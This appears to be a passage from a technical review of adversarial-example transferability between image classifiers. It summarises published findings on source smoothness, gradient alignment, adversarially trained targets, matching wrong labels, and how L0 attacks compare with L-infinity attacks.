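A larger or more accurate network is not necessarily a better source. In the 2018 matrix, the VGGs were the best sources, although their accuracy was about 71%, compared with 82.7% for the most accurate network. The four sources in the newer matrix are all small, with 3.5 to 8.1 million parameters, but their mean transfer rates range from 49% to 72%. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), ResNet-18 was a better source than the much deeper ResNet-101 for at least seven of eleven targets, two of them transformers. The paper's attack averages gradients over transformed copies of the image, and such attacks normally use L-infinity.

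Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between closely related networks. When Springer and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, targeted L-infinity examples succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet-121 but only 15.3% of the time on ResNet50V2.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) propose that two properties of the source matter most, its gradient alignment with the target and its smoothness. They measure smoothness by the strongest curvature of the loss around an image. A smooth source's gradient changes little as the image changes, so the attack is less likely to exploit a small irregularity found only in that source.

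As the perturbation budget used to adversarially train the source rises from zero, the source's smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while its alignment with ordinary targets keeps falling. Transfer therefore rises at first and later declines. Zhang and colleagues suggest that alignment falls because adversarial training trains the source on images unlike the ones its targets learned from.

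They tested this idea by training sources in other ways. The table gives untargeted L-infinity transfer at 8 steps, averaged over four targets and three training runs. The sources are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81% | 27% |
| Slight adversarial training (L2) | 87% | 58% |
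| Jacobian regularisation | 94% | 70% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97% | 52% |
| The previous two combined | 98% | 77% |
| Cutout, strongest setting | 65% | 23% |
| Label smoothing, strongest setting | 53% | 9% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 34% | 10% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 19% | 8% |

Jacobian regularisation penalises a network whose scores change sharply when the input changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network towards weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. The last four methods alter the training data. Cutout masks part of an image, label smoothing moves some of the correct label's probability to other classes, and Mixup and CutMix combine two images and their labels.

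The ranking of sources depends on more than their smoothness. Label smoothing made the sources smoother but reduced alignment so much that their examples transferred less. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation gave better sources than Jacobian regularisation, even though its sources were less smooth. On ImageNette, Jacobian regularisation gave the better sources. Zhang and colleagues also report that the augmentations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary images produced the worst sources.

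That last finding may explain part of the older results. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing are standard in training modern networks, particularly transformers, but VGG predates them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be poor sources because of how they are usually trained, not because of their design.

### Defended targets

*Defense That Attacks* also trained adversarially defended versions of its networks, using L-infinity perturbations of up to 2 steps. The next table shows how often L-infinity examples at 16 steps fooled each kind of target, as a share of the images the target originally classified correctly.

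| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | 66% | 80% |

The defence more than halved transfer from ordinary sources, even though the examples were eight times as large as those in training. But transfer was highest from defended sources to defended targets. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern with targets trained in L2. Targeted L-infinity examples from ordinary sources failed on these targets, and examples from more robust sources succeeded more often.

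*Defense That Attacks* supports its shared-features explanation with maps of influential pixels, which suggest that defended networks rely on parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on texture. Shared training may be another reason. The defended convolutional networks were all trained with one recipe without augmentation, whereas the ordinary ones came pretrained from a public collection. In Hwang and colleagues' data, adversarial examples transferred far more often between networks trained with the same recipe than between those trained with different ones.

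The best evidence on how L0 examples transfer to a target with L-infinity adversarial training is indirect. Changing a few pixels does the most damage when a network's sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels.

L-infinity training reduces a network's total sensitivity but doesn't stop the remaining sensitivity from concentrating in a few pixels. This fits Kotyan and Vargas's direct attacks on their adversarially trained ResNet, which was more vulnerable to the few-pixel (L0) attack than to the threshold (L-infinity) attack. The success of direct attacks doesn't prove that examples made on another network would also fool the ResNet, but many of them could.

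Training against L0 attacks should have the opposite weakness. It favors reducing the network's largest gradient entries, but many small entries can still add up under an L-infinity attack. *Sparse-PGD* reports that networks trained on its sparse examples resist a range of sparse attacks better than other robust networks do. If that resistance is real, and the attacks didn't just miss adversarial examples that exist, it also limits the transfer of L0 examples within the budget, since these are among the changes the network has to withstand. It doesn't limit the transfer of L-infinity examples in this way.

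### The same mistake or a different one

The source and target networks may both misclassify an example but assign it different wrong classes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, counted how often this happens with L2 attacks. In one test, they made targeted CIFAR-10 examples on a ResNet-18 and ran them on a VGG-16, then repeated the test with examples made on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together.

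| Outcome for 5,000 images | Made on ResNet-18 | Made on both networks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong label | 426 | 842 |

With ResNet-18 as the only source, 63% of the examples that fooled both networks produced the same wrong label in both. Random choices among the nine wrong classes would match 11% of the time. The attack aimed at a chosen class, so the agreement can't come only from networks confusing the same similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Adding the second source raised the share to 80%, but many more attacks on ResNet-18 failed.

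Cases where the two networks made different mistakes did not become proportionally rarer as the perturbations grew, and they occurred even between networks with the same design and initial weights. Waseda and colleagues attribute these cases to features that both networks detect but weigh differently. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 images to push ResNet-18 towards one random class and VGG-16 towards another, and succeeded in over 90% of attempts. They then trained new networks on those images, labelled with one of the two wrong classes.

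New networks trained on ResNet-18's wrong labels reached 51% to 54% accuracy on ordinary test images. With VGG-16's wrong labels, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. The images evidently contained useful patterns for both classes. The 10.2% result could mean that ResNet-18 cannot easily use the patterns that VGG-16 relies on, or that the training went wrong.

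Waseda and colleagues also tried two minimum-norm L2 attacks. The resulting examples hardly transferred, even to the source network from 20 epochs (passes through the training data) before the end of its training. These examples lie so close to the decision boundary that even the small differences between the two versions of the network were enough to prevent most transfer.

### How much of this applies to L0 examples

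He et al. tested L0 transfer on ImageNet with only two sources, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and two targets, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. In the stronger GreedyFool setting, VGG-16 was easier to fool than DenseNet-161 by 14.4 or 13.8 points, depending on the source. ResNet-50 was the better source by 17.5 points on VGG-16 and 18.2 on DenseNet-161. The pair effect, which is what remains after accounting for source and target separately, was less than 0.2 points in this setting and below 4 points in all six attack settings. On these four convolutional networks, at least, L0 transfer depended mostly on how good the source was and how weak the target was, much as L-infinity transfer does.

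Target weakness probably carries over best across attacks, as does the divide between convolutional networks and transformers, which also appeared with sparse attacks. Two results from other attacks are consistent with this. In 2018, VGG was the best source under the L1 attack too, and L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes on fewer values. Hwang and colleagues found that their similarity scores correlated at 0.91 with those from Patch-Fool, an attack on transformers that in its basic form changes a single patch of the image, though that test used only one source, ViT-S.

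A ranking of sources is less reliable across attacks, because it can change even between two L0 attacks. GreedyFool's examples transferred better from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 than in reverse, while the generator's transferred better from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. The advantage of smooth sources is also doubtful for few-pixel query attacks, because smoothness describes how the gradient behaves close to the image. These attacks never compute a gradient and may change one colour value by 200 levels.

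The stem, the network's first stage, may well matter more for L0 than for L-infinity. In a transformer with 16-by-16 patches, each pixel feeds exactly one of 196 patches, so ten changed pixels directly affect at most ten patches. A ResNet's first filters are 7 by 7 and move two pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the edge feeds 9 to 16 overlapping positions. An L-infinity example changes every patch and every position, so it doesn't depend on this difference in the same way. Two networks with different stems could therefore share many weaknesses to L-infinity examples but respond quite differently to the same ten changed pixels.
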